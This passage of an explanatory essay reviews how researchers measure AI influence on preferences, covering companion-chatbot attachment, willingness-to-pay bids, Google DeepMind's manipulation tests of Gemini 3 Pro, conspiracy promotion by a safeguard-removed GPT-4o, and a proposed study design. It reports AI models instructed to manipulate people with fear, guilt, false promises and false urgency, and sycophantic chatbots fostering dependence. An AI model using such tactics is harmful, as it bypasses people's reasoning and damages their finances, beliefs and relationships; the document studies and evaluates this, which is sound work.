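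About 44% chose to say goodbye. They had reported much more sadness about the conversations ending than the others (an average of 65.6 versus 35.9), so the choice seems to be related to attachment. But it didn't clearly depend on whether the AI was friendly or cold, since the average difference between those settings could easily have been chance (p = 0.387).

The goodbye rates in that average varied unevenly with the AI's friendliness. Goodbyes were most common with the moderately friendly AI, but they were also fairly common with the coldest one. When the researchers fitted a curve across all five settings, they found a significant upward trend with friendliness, along with bends in the curve. Afterwards, 15.8% of people who said goodbye to the coldest AI felt more negative about it, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other settings.

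Some people would say goodbye to a chatbot out of ordinary politeness. To check this, the researchers ran a separate experiment in which 1,506 people were offered the goodbye choice after a single session. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after one session. If 44% said goodbye after a month, doubled odds imply that about 28% did so after one session, when they had just met the AI. This suggests that politeness or curiosity accounts for many of the goodbyes.

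The upward trend with friendliness appeared only after repeated exposure (p = 0.003), not after one session (p = 0.842). This fits the idea that attachment takes time to develop. But a significant result in one experiment and a non-significant one in another don't prove the two differ, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two experiments. The people who reached the goodbye choice after four weeks had also completed many more conversations, so some may have felt the study needed a proper ending.

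Even a sincere goodbye doesn't show that a participant would pay to keep talking to the AI, because she was about to lose access whatever she did. A closer test would let participants do ten minutes of dull work for either another week of access or cash. Those who chose access would give up the cash, and researchers could see whether more people did so after four weeks than after one conversation.

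### Wanting AI companionship later

Participants also rated how likely they were to seek AI companionship in the future. After four weeks, ratings were 5.8 points higher among those with friendly AI than among those with cold AI, adjusted for their initial ratings. Discussing emotional topics instead of politics raised ratings by 7.5 points.

This question was about AI companionship in general, so a higher answer is some evidence that people's desire for it carried over to a new setting, beyond the one chatbot they already knew. But people gave up nothing by answering, and somebody who had just spent a month with a friendly AI could probably guess why the researchers were asking.

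In the single-session experiment, the friendliness of the AI had no detectable effect on these answers. Kirk and colleagues take this as a sign that repeated use matters. However, people in that experiment answered a month after their only conversation, while people in the four-week trial answered immediately after their last one. A single conversation may have had an effect that faded before people answered. To find out whether repetition matters, researchers would have to ask both groups after the same delay.

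Over the four weeks, friendly AI also moved participants 14.5 points towards seeing their AI as a friend instead of a tool, and raised their belief that AI is really conscious by 4.9 points. Someone who believes an AI has feelings might say goodbye for its sake, or seek its company because she expects the friendship to be mutual. Her tastes may not have changed in either case. Researchers could test this by explaining to participants how the AI produced its claims of human experience, then asking them again about companionship.

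### Bids for AI assistants

The four-week trial didn't report what people would pay for continued access. In PRISM-X, the study mentioned earlier that Hannah Rose Kirk also led, people bid for weekly subscriptions to four chatbots, all versions of Meta's Llama model. The average bid was $2.96 a week. Compared with the standard version, people bid 33 cents more for one trained on feedback from many users, 43 cents more for one also tailored to the individual participant, and 22 cents less for one that only received a written description of the participant.

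The instructions described a real purchase, although Kirk and colleagues call these bids hypothetical. The bids used a version of the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, in which anyone who bid enough for a randomly chosen chatbot would receive a subscription at cost. Participants learned only afterwards that there were no subscriptions.

The bids were therefore not binding, though many participants probably thought they were. Exaggerating seemed to risk real money for those who believed the instructions, but others may have doubted that a university study would sell them a chatbot. The researchers didn't randomise whether the purchase was real, so nobody knows how much difference a real purchase would have made. Using such instructions repeatedly would also teach frequent study participants not to believe them.

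Misunderstanding seems to have raised the bids. Participants answered two practice questions about what a bidder would pay, and each correct answer was associated with a bid about 50 cents lower. But the differences between the chatbots stayed the same when the researchers adjusted for understanding, so the comparison between chatbots is more trustworthy than the average bid of $2.96.

The two trained chatbots were more sycophantic and more relationship-seeking than the others, but they also gave longer and more specific answers, so the higher bids can't show which of these qualities people were willing to pay for. The bids also can't show whether using a chatbot makes people want it, because each participant had only one session of about 52 minutes and made no bids before it.

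It is unclear how the 43 cents would change after a month. If it shrank by the same proportion as the friendly AI's advantage in engagement did in the four-week trial, it would fall to about 16 cents. If it followed people's sadness about losing access, it might grow. A trial that collected real bids at the start and end of the month could show whether the price follows how much people like the AI or how attached they are to it.

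### Paying more for something liked less

The price someone will pay for access depends on how good her life is with it and how good it would be without it. A chatbot can raise that price by improving the first or worsening the second. Suppose that Dana puts a money value on a week of her free time. Before she starts using a companion chatbot, she correctly expects a week with it to be worth $16 and a week without it to be worth $14, so she would pay $2. After a month she would pay $5, for one of these reasons:

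| What has changed | Week with the chatbot | Week without it | Most she would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| She enjoys it more | $19 | $14 | $5 |
| She misses it when it is gone | $16 | $11 | $5 |
| She enjoys it less and misses it even more | $13 | $8 | $5 |

In the last row, Dana pays more than ever for the chatbot, even though it has made her worse off. Her week is worth $13 with it and would have been worth $14 if she had never started. Her bid is sincere, because stopping now would cost her another $5, but it doesn't show that the chatbot is good for her.

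Social media may already make life without it worse, though for a different reason. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues) found that college students demanded money to leave TikTok or Instagram, but large shares of active users would prefer the platforms not to exist. They wanted to stay partly because everybody else was there. A companion chatbot could make life without it worse more directly, by changing how users feel about other people. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), people who spent three weeks discussing personal problems with a flattering AI became less satisfied with their real social interactions than people who used a neutral one.

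There is no good evidence that participants in the four-week trial ended up like Dana in the last row. Friendly AI had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health. It made them feel slightly better just after conversations, but this benefit shrank over the month.

People can also have good reasons to pay more for something while enjoying it less. The students in Beijing became more pessimistic about China's economy after reading foreign news, and some then paid to keep reading it. They may not have enjoyed it, but they could reasonably have decided that being well informed was worth the money. Someone might continue with an AI language tutor after the novelty wears off because she now cares more about speaking Spanish. Both cases could meet the standard for genuine preference change set out earlier.

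Habit, dependence and a new preference can all raise a person's bid, so a single bid isn't enough to tell them apart. With a habit, past use makes further use more attractive, and the attraction usually weakens after a break. A dependent person keeps seeking something even though she would rather want it less.

### Limits, breaks and regret

Researchers can look for dependence by offering people a way to limit their own use. After the month of use, they could sell an app that blocks the chatbot after 15 minutes a day, starting next week, with no way to switch it off. Someone who pays for this expects to use the chatbot more than she now thinks she should. She may still want some access, so she could consistently pay $5 for the chatbot and another $1 for the limit.

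People might also buy the limit because they want to seem disciplined or think the researcher wants them to. To measure this, the researchers could offer a random half of participants a limit on a weather app instead. Suppose that these shares would pay at least $1:

| Limit | After a friendly AI | After a cold AI | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 30% | 18% | 12 |
| Weather app | 8% | 7% | 1 |

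The friendly AI would then have led about 11 of every 100 people to want limits on their use. The number who use it more than they would like could be higher, since some don't expect to overuse it and others think they can stop without help. Asking people to predict their next week's use would help find the first group. If they regularly use the chatbot for twice as long as they predicted, their refusal to buy a limit is weak evidence that they are in control. The researchers shouldn't pay much for accurate predictions, though, because people could earn the money by changing their use to match.

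A break from the chatbot would help identify habits. Suppose that people bid $2 for a month of access before they start and $5 after four weeks. Researchers then take the chatbot away from a random half for two weeks and ask everyone to bid again. If the average is $5 for those who kept using it and $3 for those who had the break, recent use accounts for $2 of the $3 increase. The remaining $1 could reflect a new taste or something people learned about the chatbot. But people can also learn from a break, as they may have with Facebook, so some of the $2 could come from discovering that they don't need the chatbot. The result also depends on when people bid, because someone who badly misses the chatbot might bid more on the second day of the break than on the fourteenth.

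Self-reported regret is hard to interpret. If the researcher has just asked Dana whether the chatbot took up too much of her time, that question may lead her to say she wishes she had never started using it. She may also regret the hours she spent on it and still want to continue. It is probably better to ask her after a break than during heavy use, because she will have recently experienced life both with and without it.

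Researchers could offer a former user $1 to accept another free month of the chatbot. If she were just bored with it, she could take the dollar and never open it. Giving up the money suggests that she wants to keep the chatbot away from herself. Some people would refuse because they worry about privacy or dislike the company that makes it, so researchers should make the same offer to people who have never used it. They could also offer both groups a free month of a different AI companion, to see whether former users are avoiding one chatbot or all of them.

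## Manipulation tests run by AI developers

At least one AI developer now uses choices about money to test how well its models can manipulate people. The largest published example, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), reports nine experiments that Google DeepMind ran on its Gemini 3 Pro model. The model changed people's stated views on public policy, investments and food supplements, but it clearly changed what they did with money only in the investment task. That was the only task where people could expect to profit by spending the money.

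### Two chatbots and a set of cards

The experiments involved 10,101 people: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. Each person dealt with one subject. They gave a rating from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, rated it again, and then decided whether to act on their new rating. The researchers randomly assigned people to learn in one of three ways:

- **Manipulative AI:** Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to pursue it with specific manipulative tactics.
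- **Goal-only AI:** the model had the same kind of hidden goal, with instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.
- **Cards:** people read static information cards and did not talk to an AI.

The cards were one-sided too. On public policy, for example, each person read six arguments that were either all for the policy or all against it. The experiments therefore measure how much more the AI achieved than one-sided cards did. Most of the studies described earlier used a neutral control group, so their effects aren't directly comparable with these. People also had to exchange at least five messages with the AI, which may have made them think harder about the subject than reading cards did.

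### Three uses for a bonus

The choices about money differed by subject:

- **Policy:** people could give any part of a guaranteed bonus of $3, £3 or ₹180 to a group campaigning on the policy.
- **Finance:** people had divided an imaginary $1,000 (or a local equivalent) between a steady fund and a risky one. They then received a real-sounding extra bonus, $1 in the United States, and could keep it or stake it on their plan.
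- **Health:** people had compared two supplements, for instance a fast sleeping pill that can cause morning grogginess and a slower, gentler one. They could give up part or all of their bonus for a trial of the one they preferred, lasting three to seven days.

The table gives the share who spent any money, with odds ratios and 95% confidence intervals for the comparison with the cards:

| Choice | Cards | Goal-only AI | Manipulative AI |
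|---|---|---|---|
| Donate to a campaign | 12.1% | 14.6%; 1.25 (0.98 to 1.58) | 14.7%; 1.25 (0.99 to 1.58) |
| Stake money on the plan | 52.1% | 59.9%; 1.38 (1.16 to 1.63) | 62.3%; 1.52 (1.28 to 1.81) |
| Pay for a supplement trial | 9.7% | 9.9%; 1.02 (0.77 to 1.36) | 11.0%; 1.16 (0.87 to 1.53) |

An odds ratio compares the number of people who did something, divided by the number who didn't, in two groups. After talking to the manipulative AI, 713 people staked money and 431 didn't. After the cards, 531 did and 489 didn't. The odds ratio is therefore

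(713/431) / (531/489) = 1.52

A ratio of 1 would mean that the AI did no better than the cards. Only the intervals for finance exclude 1.

Stated views moved more. These are the shares of people who started on the opposite side from the AI or the cards and ended up agreeing with them:

| Subject | Cards | Goal-only AI | Manipulative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 31.5% | 45.7%; 1.83 (1.43 to 2.35) | 49%; 2.10 (1.64 to 2.69) |
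| Finance | 35.2% | 62.3%; 3.05 (2.33 to 3.98) | 65.1%; 3.44 (2.63 to 4.51) |
| Health | 46.3% | 40.7%; 0.79 (0.62 to 1.02) | 55.1%; 1.42 (1.11 to 1.82) |

On health, the manipulative AI changed more people's minds than the cards did, but the goal-only AI did no better than the cards and was worse at strengthening the views of people who already leaned its way (an odds ratio of 0.73). The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews by other users. Participants also found the AI more repetitive and less helpful on health than on the other subjects, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its built-in safeguards on health topics may have made it duller to talk to.

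Akbulut and colleagues call all these changes "belief change", but they asked different kinds of questions about finance and health. For finance, they asked people which split would earn the most over five years, and the answer is close to a belief as defined earlier. For health, they asked which supplement people preferred, and the answer depends on both what people believe about the pills and how much they mind feeling groggy.

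### Staking a dollar is not much of a sacrifice

The stake doubled if the plan gained more than 5%, halved if it lost more than 5%, and otherwise came back unchanged. If g is the chance of such a gain and d the chance of such a loss, a staked dollar is worth on average

1 + g − d/2

Staking makes money on average if a gain is more than half as likely as a loss. These terms were more generous than those of a normal investment, as stated in the instructions.

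Some plans carried hardly any risk. The researchers told American and British participants that the steady fund might gain around 8% in a good year and lose around 2% in a bad one. By those figures, someone who had put everything in the steady fund would either double her dollar or get it back. The risky fund might gain or lose 25%, so someone who had put everything in it would either double her dollar or lose half of it. Moving people to the steady fund would therefore make staking more attractive, and moving them to the risky fund would make it less attractive.

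An AI could raise the share of people who stake money by making them more confident in their plan, steering them towards the steady fund or making them more comfortable with risk. Only the last is a change in taste. The published results combine people whom the AI steered towards each fund, so they can't show which explanation is right. Akbulut and colleagues also raise the possibility that a conversation helped people understand investing better than the cards did.

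The task is also a poor test of whether people are just being polite, because someone who stakes the dollar only to be agreeable can expect to make money. The clearest financial effect in these experiments therefore comes from a choice that may have required no sacrifice.

### Donating to whichever side she ended on

The donations did require a sacrifice, and the AI probably raised them slightly, though the evidence is weak. The two AI groups donated at almost the same rate, so it is reasonable to combine them. By a rough calculation that does not appear in the paper, 14.6% of the combined group donated, compared with 12.1% after the cards, for an odds ratio of 1.25 and an interval from 1.02 to 1.54. The difference is only just statistically significant, and it would not remain significant after correcting for the many other comparisons in the study.

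The meaning of such a rise is also unclear. The researchers matched the campaign group to each person's final rating, so someone who ended up in favour of high-speed rail could give only to a group that supported it. A donation counted as a success for the AI if the group was on the AI's side. The number of successes can therefore rise because more people end up on that side, even if these additional people are no more willing to donate than the others there.

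The published figures allow an estimate of how much this mattered. If everybody who started on the AI's side or exactly in the middle ended up on its side, then about 77% of the manipulative AI's group finished there, compared with 69% of the group that read cards. Among these people, about 19.0% donated after the AI and 17.5% after the cards. If both had donated at the lower rate, the share of the whole group that donated would still have risen from 12.1% with the cards to 13.5% with the AI. So the larger number of people on the AI's side could explain slightly more than half of the small increase in donations.

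If people who had just changed sides donated as often as long-standing supporters, that would be good evidence that many of them were sincere. But the published figures don't separate the two groups, so the extra donations could all have come from mobilising people who agreed with the AI from the start.

Offering participants only the campaign group that matches their final rating causes another problem. A woman who opposes basic income might mark 60 instead of 40 because the chatbot has been patient with her. She can then give her money to a campaign for basic income or keep it, and she keeps it. More than 80% of sincere supporters probably do the same, so the researchers learn almost nothing from her refusal. If she could have chosen between campaigns for and against the policy, she might have given the money to the one against, and the researchers would have learned that her rating was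 only polite.

### Paying for the supplement she now prefers

The supplement trial has the same weakness as the dollar offer in the e-book experiment. The AI tried to change which of two supplements people preferred, but the researchers then asked them to choose between their preferred supplement and cash. Suppose a man would pay 60 cents to try a gentle sleeping pill and 40 cents to try a fast one. A chatbot convinces him that grogginess is no great problem, and he would now pay 60 cents for the fast pill and 40 for the gentle one. His preference has reversed, but his preferred pill is still worth 60 cents to him, so he makes the same choice between the pill and the cash.

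The lack of a financial effect in health is therefore poor evidence that the changes in ratings were insincere. It mainly suggests that the AI didn't make people want supplements much more in general, which wasn't its goal. A much better test of what the AI was trying to change would be a choice between free trials of the two supplements, with a small bonus for taking the one the AI had argued against.

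### What participants thought they were paying for

None of the campaign groups, funds or supplements existed. The researchers told participants in the policy experiments that they were working with local non-profit organisations, and did not allow them to leave the browser window, so nobody could look the groups up. They told the other participants that the study was testing an AI investment or health platform. Participants learned the truth only at the end, from a video and a written explanation followed by a compulsory quiz.

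Akbulut and colleagues call the donations "ostensible" and confirm that no money was invested. They don't say what participants finally received, or whether people who gave up part of their bonus got it back. The size of the stake in India is also unclear, because the main text gives it as ₹180 and the participants' instructions as ₹60.

Inventing the organisations lets researchers create matching groups on both sides of any issue, and no real campaign gains or loses money because of an experiment. If participants believed the story, their choices were as informative as real ones. But experienced online workers may have doubted it, and so had little reason to treat the money as real. Others may have believed it but refused to give to a charity they had never heard of. Both reactions would make donations a less sensitive measure of what people wanted.

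All participants made these choices soon after the chat or the cards, within the same study and before the researchers revealed the deception, so the results don't show whether any change lasted. A participant who wanted to please the researchers could also see fairly easily that the donation was a follow-up to the rating she had just given.

Factors other than AI influence can affect these choices. On policy and health, people in India were more likely to commit money than people in the UK or the United States, though their views strengthened less often. They may have trusted the researchers more, been more eager to help, or cared more about the causes. This comparison combined all three groups, including people who only read cards, so it doesn't show that the AI had more influence in India.

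### Manipulative tactics and their results

The researchers also counted how often the AI used any of eight manipulative tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. The manipulative AI used at least one in 30.3% of its messages, compared with 8.8% for the goal-only AI, which had not been asked to manipulate people.

The manipulative AI used more than three times as much manipulation as the goal-only AI, but its results were little different. It did better at strengthening views on investments and shifting preferences between supplements, but no better at any of the money tasks or at changing views on policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in people's views, and attacks on other groups with more. These correlations don't establish cause, since the AI may have appealed to guilt when someone was already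 resisting.

The counts are uncertain because another language model did the counting. It agreed with experts on 95% of clear examples, but it agreed with the people checking it on only 57% of a set of harder cases.

The money choices measure the effects of persuasion in general, including honest persuasion. Someone may donate because the AI frightened her or because it gave her a good argument, and the donation looks the same either way. Akbulut and colleagues recognise this by calling the measure "persuasive efficacy".

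### How the results affect a release decision

Google DeepMind published a smaller version of this test when it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The company's safety rules define "critical capability levels", abilities that could make severe harm more likely without added protections. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced one for harmful manipulation in September 2025, and the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still calls it exploratory. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough that additional severe harm can reasonably be expected.

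Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 people in the UK, of whom 421 talked to an AI instructed to persuade them and 189 read cards. The study measured opinions and willingness to sign a petition and to donate. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the cards on most measures and did not differ significantly from the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), a shorter summary for the public, covers this in one table row, which reports "no significant uplift versus prior models" and a result below the company's alert threshold.

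The comparison between models is weak evidence, at least for donations. If about 15% of people donate, as in the larger study, then even with 421 people talking to each model, the difference would have to be about 7 percentage points for the researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. In the larger study, the AI's advantage over the cards was under 3 points. Gemini 3 Pro could therefore have been twice as good as its predecessor at raising donations without the researchers detecting it.

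The company's threshold doesn't require the change in behaviour to be sincere or lasting. That makes sense for its purpose, because a fraudster who uses a chatbot to take people's savings doesn't care whether the victims came to like the investment or just found it hard to say no.

In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, a post announcing the larger study, King (2026) warns that behaviour in these experiments doesn't necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. Giving up 30 cents of a bonus is very different from emptying a bank account. But researchers can't ethically cause the harm they want to measure, so they need a small substitute. Google DeepMind has released the materials to repeat the study. It also plans to test audio, video and AI agents, and is exploring how to study deeply held personal beliefs ethically.

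### What other tests measure

Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI also mention manipulation or related ideas in public documents about their models, according to Akbulut and colleagues. Some outside tests of these companies' models measure only what the AI does. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, counts how often models try to argue for harmful or conspiratorial positions. In August 2025, versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini nearly always tried when the topic was a controversy or a conspiracy theory. The follow-up found that newer GPT and Claude models had improved, while Gemini had got worse.

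Such tests are cheap enough to repeat for every new model, and a model that refuses to argue for terrorism can't persuade anybody to support it. But Google DeepMind's results suggest that counting attempts poorly predicts how people will respond, so researchers need human participants for that. The UK AI Security Institute's petition and fundraising studies, described earlier, used real causes, and the fundraising study gave people a new chance to donate months later. Both are therefore stronger tests of lasting influence than Google DeepMind's, though they covered neither investments nor health.

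### Manipulation in European rules

European rules give developers a reason to run these tests. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary and helps companies follow the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, companies that sign the code's safety chapter must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that companies must develop scenarios of how each risk could occur. If a company finds a risk unacceptable, it must reduce the risk and assess it again.

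Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation by its method. In their view, an AI manipulates someone when it tries to influence her by bypassing her reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts, and this wrongs her even if the attempt fails. They contrast this with the AI Act and the code, which define harmful manipulation mainly by its results. Article 5 of the Act, for example, bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

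Under the first definition, researchers can learn a lot from transcripts of what the AI wrote. Under the second, they need to know what people did afterwards and what it cost them, so a choice with money at stake is more relevant than a rating. Neither definition depends on whether the person's preferences changed.

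## How to build these measures into an influence evaluation

No published study of AI influence combines all the measures described so far. The study proposed below would. Researchers have already used most of its steps separately, but nobody has tested them together, and some interfere with each other.

The proposed study again uses basic income as its topic. A chatbot argues for the policy, and participants make several choices involving real money. Each time, they can take a small payment for themselves, send $5 of the researchers' money to a group campaigning for basic income, or send the $5 to a group campaigning against it. Offering both campaigns avoids a weakness of Google DeepMind's donation task.

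### A choice before the chat

Ruth, an invented participant, starts with a survey on several public issues, where she rates her support for basic income at 30 out of 100. She then makes the money decision for the first time, turning down $3 for herself to send $5 to the campaign against basic income.

Researchers should record both a rating and a choice before the chat. Hackenburg and colleagues recorded only ratings before the chats in their petition study. Someone who rates basic income at 80 but keeps the cash before the chat, then gives it up to support the policy afterwards, has probably been mobilised to act on a view they already held. Ruth gave up $3 to oppose the policy before the chat. If she gives up $3 to support it afterwards, mobilisation can't explain the change.

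The drawback is that making this first choice can change what a person wants. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people come to value what they chose more and what they rejected less, mostly when their preferences were initially weak or uncertain. Many people have hardly thought about basic income, so choosing a side could harden their views and make the chatbot look less persuasive than it is. A small random group could skip the first choice, and comparing them with the other participants would show how much it affects the results.

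### Three groups and two prices

A week later, the researchers randomly assign participants to talk with an AI that argues for basic income, talk with an AI about autumn, or read a page of arguments for basic income.

Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues (2026), in *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees*, show why both comparison groups are useful. In their first experiment, with 554 British adults, the most effective AI led people through a role-play in the first person. These are its effects on two 100-point ratings:

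| Rating | Compared with a neutral chat | Compared with a static flyer |
|---|---|---|
| Support for refugees | 9.7 points | 7.5 points |
| Support for refugee policies | 5.7 points | 2.8 points, possibly chance |

The effect on policy views is about half as large when the comparison is a flyer instead of a neutral chat. With only the neutral chat as a comparison, the whole effect would have seemed to come from the conversation.

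The role-play had no clear effect on how people perceived refugees, for instance as a threat. It may have made people care more about refugees without changing what they believed about them. But people who have just played a role designed to create sympathy for refugees can also guess which ratings would please the researchers, and they give up nothing by choosing those ratings. Two weeks after a later experiment, the effects were weaker and could have been due to chance.

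Ruth's study also varies the price. A random half of participants can take $1 for themselves and the other half can take $3, much as Hackenburg and colleagues varied bonuses from £0.50 to £4. Each person's price stays the same throughout. At the start, the researchers tell Ruth that they will pick one of her decisions from these two sessions at random and carry it out. She will make five, so each decision to give up $3 costs her 60 cents on average. Adding more questions would lower that average cost.

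### Swap, correction and disclosure

Ruth talks with the persuading AI for ten minutes. It tells her several true things and one false one, that nobody in a large trial worked less. She now rates basic income at 70 and sends the $5 to the campaign for it.

The researchers then offer Ruth 25 cents to go back to her original choice, and she declines. Unlike the dollar offer in the e-book study, this offer has her choose between the two campaigns whose ranking the chatbot tried to change. Participants in the other two groups who have changed their choice get the same offer.

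The next step is a correction. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested one after an AI had argued for conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. With a version of GPT-4o that had its safeguards removed, average belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100. They then told people that the AI had misled them, and an AI rebutted the false claims in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending nearly 6 points below where it started. In a repeat with the ordinary GPT-4o, one participant's confidence that the government uses chemtrails to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99%, then fell to 10% after the correction.

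Removing the false claims alone should have returned belief to about its original level. Belief probably fell further because the second conversation also argued against the theory and people had just learned that the AI had deceived them. Ruth's correction is therefore a single sentence with the accurate employment figure, and it doesn't mention the AI. All three groups read it and choose again. Ruth stays with the campaign for basic income.

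Finally, a random half of the persuaded group learn that the researchers instructed the AI to argue for the policy. The other half hear nothing new, which provides a comparison that Salvi and colleagues lacked. Everyone then chooses again. Ruth, who is in the half that learns about the instruction, is annoyed and takes the $3.

### Five weeks later

A survey company invites Ruth to a study of household spending. The same three options appear near the end, after questions about rent and groceries, and her decision counts. She sends $5 to the campaign for basic income.

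Perhaps she took the cash earlier because she was angry, or because she thought the researchers expected her to object, and her support for the policy had survived underneath. Or she may have read something about basic income in the meantime. Her own history can't settle this, so the researchers have to compare whole groups. The results might look like this, with invented figures for the share who choose the campaign for basic income:

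| When they chose | Ruth | Persuading AI | Neutral chat | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | Against | 35% | 35% | 0 |
| After the chat | For | 54% | 35% | 19 |
| After the swap offer | For | 51% | 35% | 16 |
| After the correction | For | 45% | 35% | 10 |
| After disclosure | Cash | 40% | 35% | 5 |
| Five weeks later | For | 40% | 35% | 5 |

The last two rows include only the people who learned about the AI's instructions. Suppose the others stayed at 45% on the day but had also fallen to 40% five weeks later. Disclosure would then have lowered support immediately but made no difference by five weeks.

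Every step of the analysis should include everyone in each group. Comparing only those who changed their choice would undo the randomisation, because the people a persuasive chatbot wins over may differ from those who change their minds after a control conversation about autumn.

### What different results would suggest

| Result | Most likely reading | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings rise but choices don't | People were being polite | The change is real but worth less than the price |
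| Choices change at $1 but not at $3 | A weak preference, or a weak wish to please | The study had too few people at $3 |
| Choices reverse after the correction | A new belief that depended on the false claim | People stopped trusting the AI, or obeyed the hint |
| Choices reverse after disclosure | People reject how the AI influenced them | They think the researchers expect them to object |
| Choices persist through everything | Genuine preference change | Other new beliefs, or a wish to be consistent |
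| Acts rise only among prior supporters | Mobilisation | Their support grew, but they were already at the top of the scale |

Researchers should check for mobilisation first, because it can produce most of the other patterns. If existing supporters start giving after the chat and still give five weeks later, the increase in the whole group's average giving will persist throughout, even if nobody has changed sides.

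Even among people like Ruth, who paid to oppose the policy at first, persistence could reflect a belief that the researchers never thought to correct. Paying for correct answers to factual questions in the final survey would help find such beliefs. If participants may still be answering to please the researchers, the researchers can add the hints that de Quidt and colleagues use to bound this effect, though hints in the final survey would ruin its disguise.

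### How many people the study needs

The most important comparison is the last one. Suppose that 35% of the neutral group choose the campaign for basic income five weeks later, about the same as the share of people who kept a book instead of taking a dollar in Salvi and colleagues' study. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40%. The number of people they need in each group at that point is roughly

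n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.35 and p₂ is 0.40. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false positives, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. This gives

n = 7.84 × (0.2275 + 0.24) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,470

If 60% of people return, the researchers have to recruit about 2,450 for each group.

Return rates vary a lot. In Velez and colleagues' study, 81% of participants completed the final survey after eight weeks of regular payments. Hackenburg and colleagues got about 69% back after five to ten months in their study comparing AI with expert persuaders, and Kirk and colleagues got back 530 of 1,500 people (35%) after two years. A disguised invitation can't appeal to people's interest in the earlier study, so 60% seems a reasonable guess for the return rate. At 35%, each group would need 4,200 recruits.

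A lasting rise of 5 points may be optimistic. The persuasive chats in the second petition experiment raised signing by 19.7 points. If only 14% of that increase lasted, as happened with opinions months after a conversation, the difference would be under 3 points. Detecting it would require about 4,600 people per group at the follow-up, which means recruiting 7,700.

If the baseline choice has a correlation of 0.6 with the final choice, adjusting for it reduces the number of people needed by 0.6², or 36%, so 940 per group would be enough to detect the 5-point rise.

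Splitting the groups increases the number of people needed. The researchers would need four times as many people to detect a 5-point gap between the chatbot's effects at $1 and $3. Disclosure also splits the persuaded group in two, and because it may change later choices, each half needs its own 2,450 recruits. With the neutral and reading groups, the total is 9,800 people.

### The cost, and what to drop first

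Suppose pay is $12 an hour, the first two sessions take half an hour together, and the final survey takes ten minutes. Each recruit costs $6 plus up to $5 for the decision the researchers carry out. Each person who returns costs another $2 plus up to $5. For 9,800 recruits, the total is at most about $150,000, before recruitment fees and the cost of running the AI.

The reading group is the first thing to drop, which saves a quarter of the money. The group shows whether a conversation works better than a page of text, which matters for judging AI but not for telling preference change from compliance.

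The researchers could next save money by moving the disclosure of the influence from the day of the chat to straight after the final choice. They would tell a random half of the persuaded group, then let everyone choose again. This would cut the number of recruits by another quarter, to 4,900, at a cost of up to about $75,000. The study would still show whether people reject their new choice when they learn where it came from, but not whether that rejection lasts.

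Using only the $3 price saves little money, but it makes the result easier to interpret. Dropping the swap and the correction saves only a couple of minutes each, but a small study might still do better without them, because every extra question makes participants more likely to guess the purpose. The baseline choice, the neutral chat and the delayed choice are the last things to cut. A study with only these three couldn't show why an effect faded, but it could show whether people still paid to act on their new view weeks later.

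### Hiding the purpose without lying about the money

Participants have to believe that their choices have real consequences. Salvi and colleagues recruited only people who had agreed to take part in studies involving deception, and those people have good reason to wonder whether a payment is real.

Ruth's study, unlike Google DeepMind's, uses real campaigns and carries out participants' decisions, so it doesn't need to lie about money. But it hides the AI's instructions and the link between the surveys. A consent form can say in general terms that the researchers will withhold some information until the end and that later invitations may come from related studies. Velez and colleagues' participants knew that they might encounter persuasive content. A warning like this may make people more guarded, but honesty seems to justify that risk.

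The AI's false claim is harder to handle. Researchers could tell the AI to make a specific false claim, which would be easy to correct but would mean deliberately deceiving participants. Or they could let the AI argue freely and check its claims afterwards. In Costello and colleagues' conversations with the ordinary GPT-4o, about 23% of the relevant factual claims were false. Telling the model to use only accurate arguments reduced this to about 6%, and it then raised belief in conspiracies by 4.6 points instead of 11.9. An evaluation that allows only honest arguments is safer for participants, but it could badly underestimate how much influence a dishonest operator could have.

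Using real campaigns also moves real money towards one political side. The researchers could offset this with a donation to the other side, but then participants' choices would no longer have much effect. It is probably better to pick causes where a few hundred extra dollars would do little harm.

### Leaving people with preferences they did not choose

If the chatbot succeeds, some participants will leave with a preference they never asked for. The delayed choice requires the researchers not to try to change that preference for five weeks, and half of the persuaded group won't know how they got it. This would be hard to defend just before a referendum on basic income, and worse if the chatbot were encouraging people to gamble or to rely on it instead of their friends.

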